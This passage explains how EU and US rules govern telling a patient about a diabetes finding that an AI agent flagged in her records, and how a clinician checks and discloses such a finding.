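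The law requires less than that in many cases. The AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, but this duty covers only the standalone group, not medical devices. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, but the restriction usually doesn't apply to a finding that a doctor has reviewed. In a 2023 case about credit scores, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the restriction may still apply if hospital staff approve every flag without looking. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. It doesn't cover a finding that the agent shows only to a doctor.

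Under the European Health Data Space, a researcher working on coded records who finds something important about one patient's health must report it to the national body, which informs the organisation that supplied the data. That organisation can identify the patient, so the researcher doesn't need to learn her name. The organisation can then tell her or her doctor, under national law, unless she has asked not to know.

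In ordinary care, a clinician should check the finding before anyone tells the patient. Many US patients can read new notes online as soon as staff sign them, so patient 417 might otherwise learn from a website that she "probably has diabetes". A doctor could tell her that a blood test last November was in the diabetic range, that a computer program found it in her records, and that she needs a second test to confirm it. If that test is normal, staff should correct the agent's statement everywhere it appears in her chart, including notes it was copied into.
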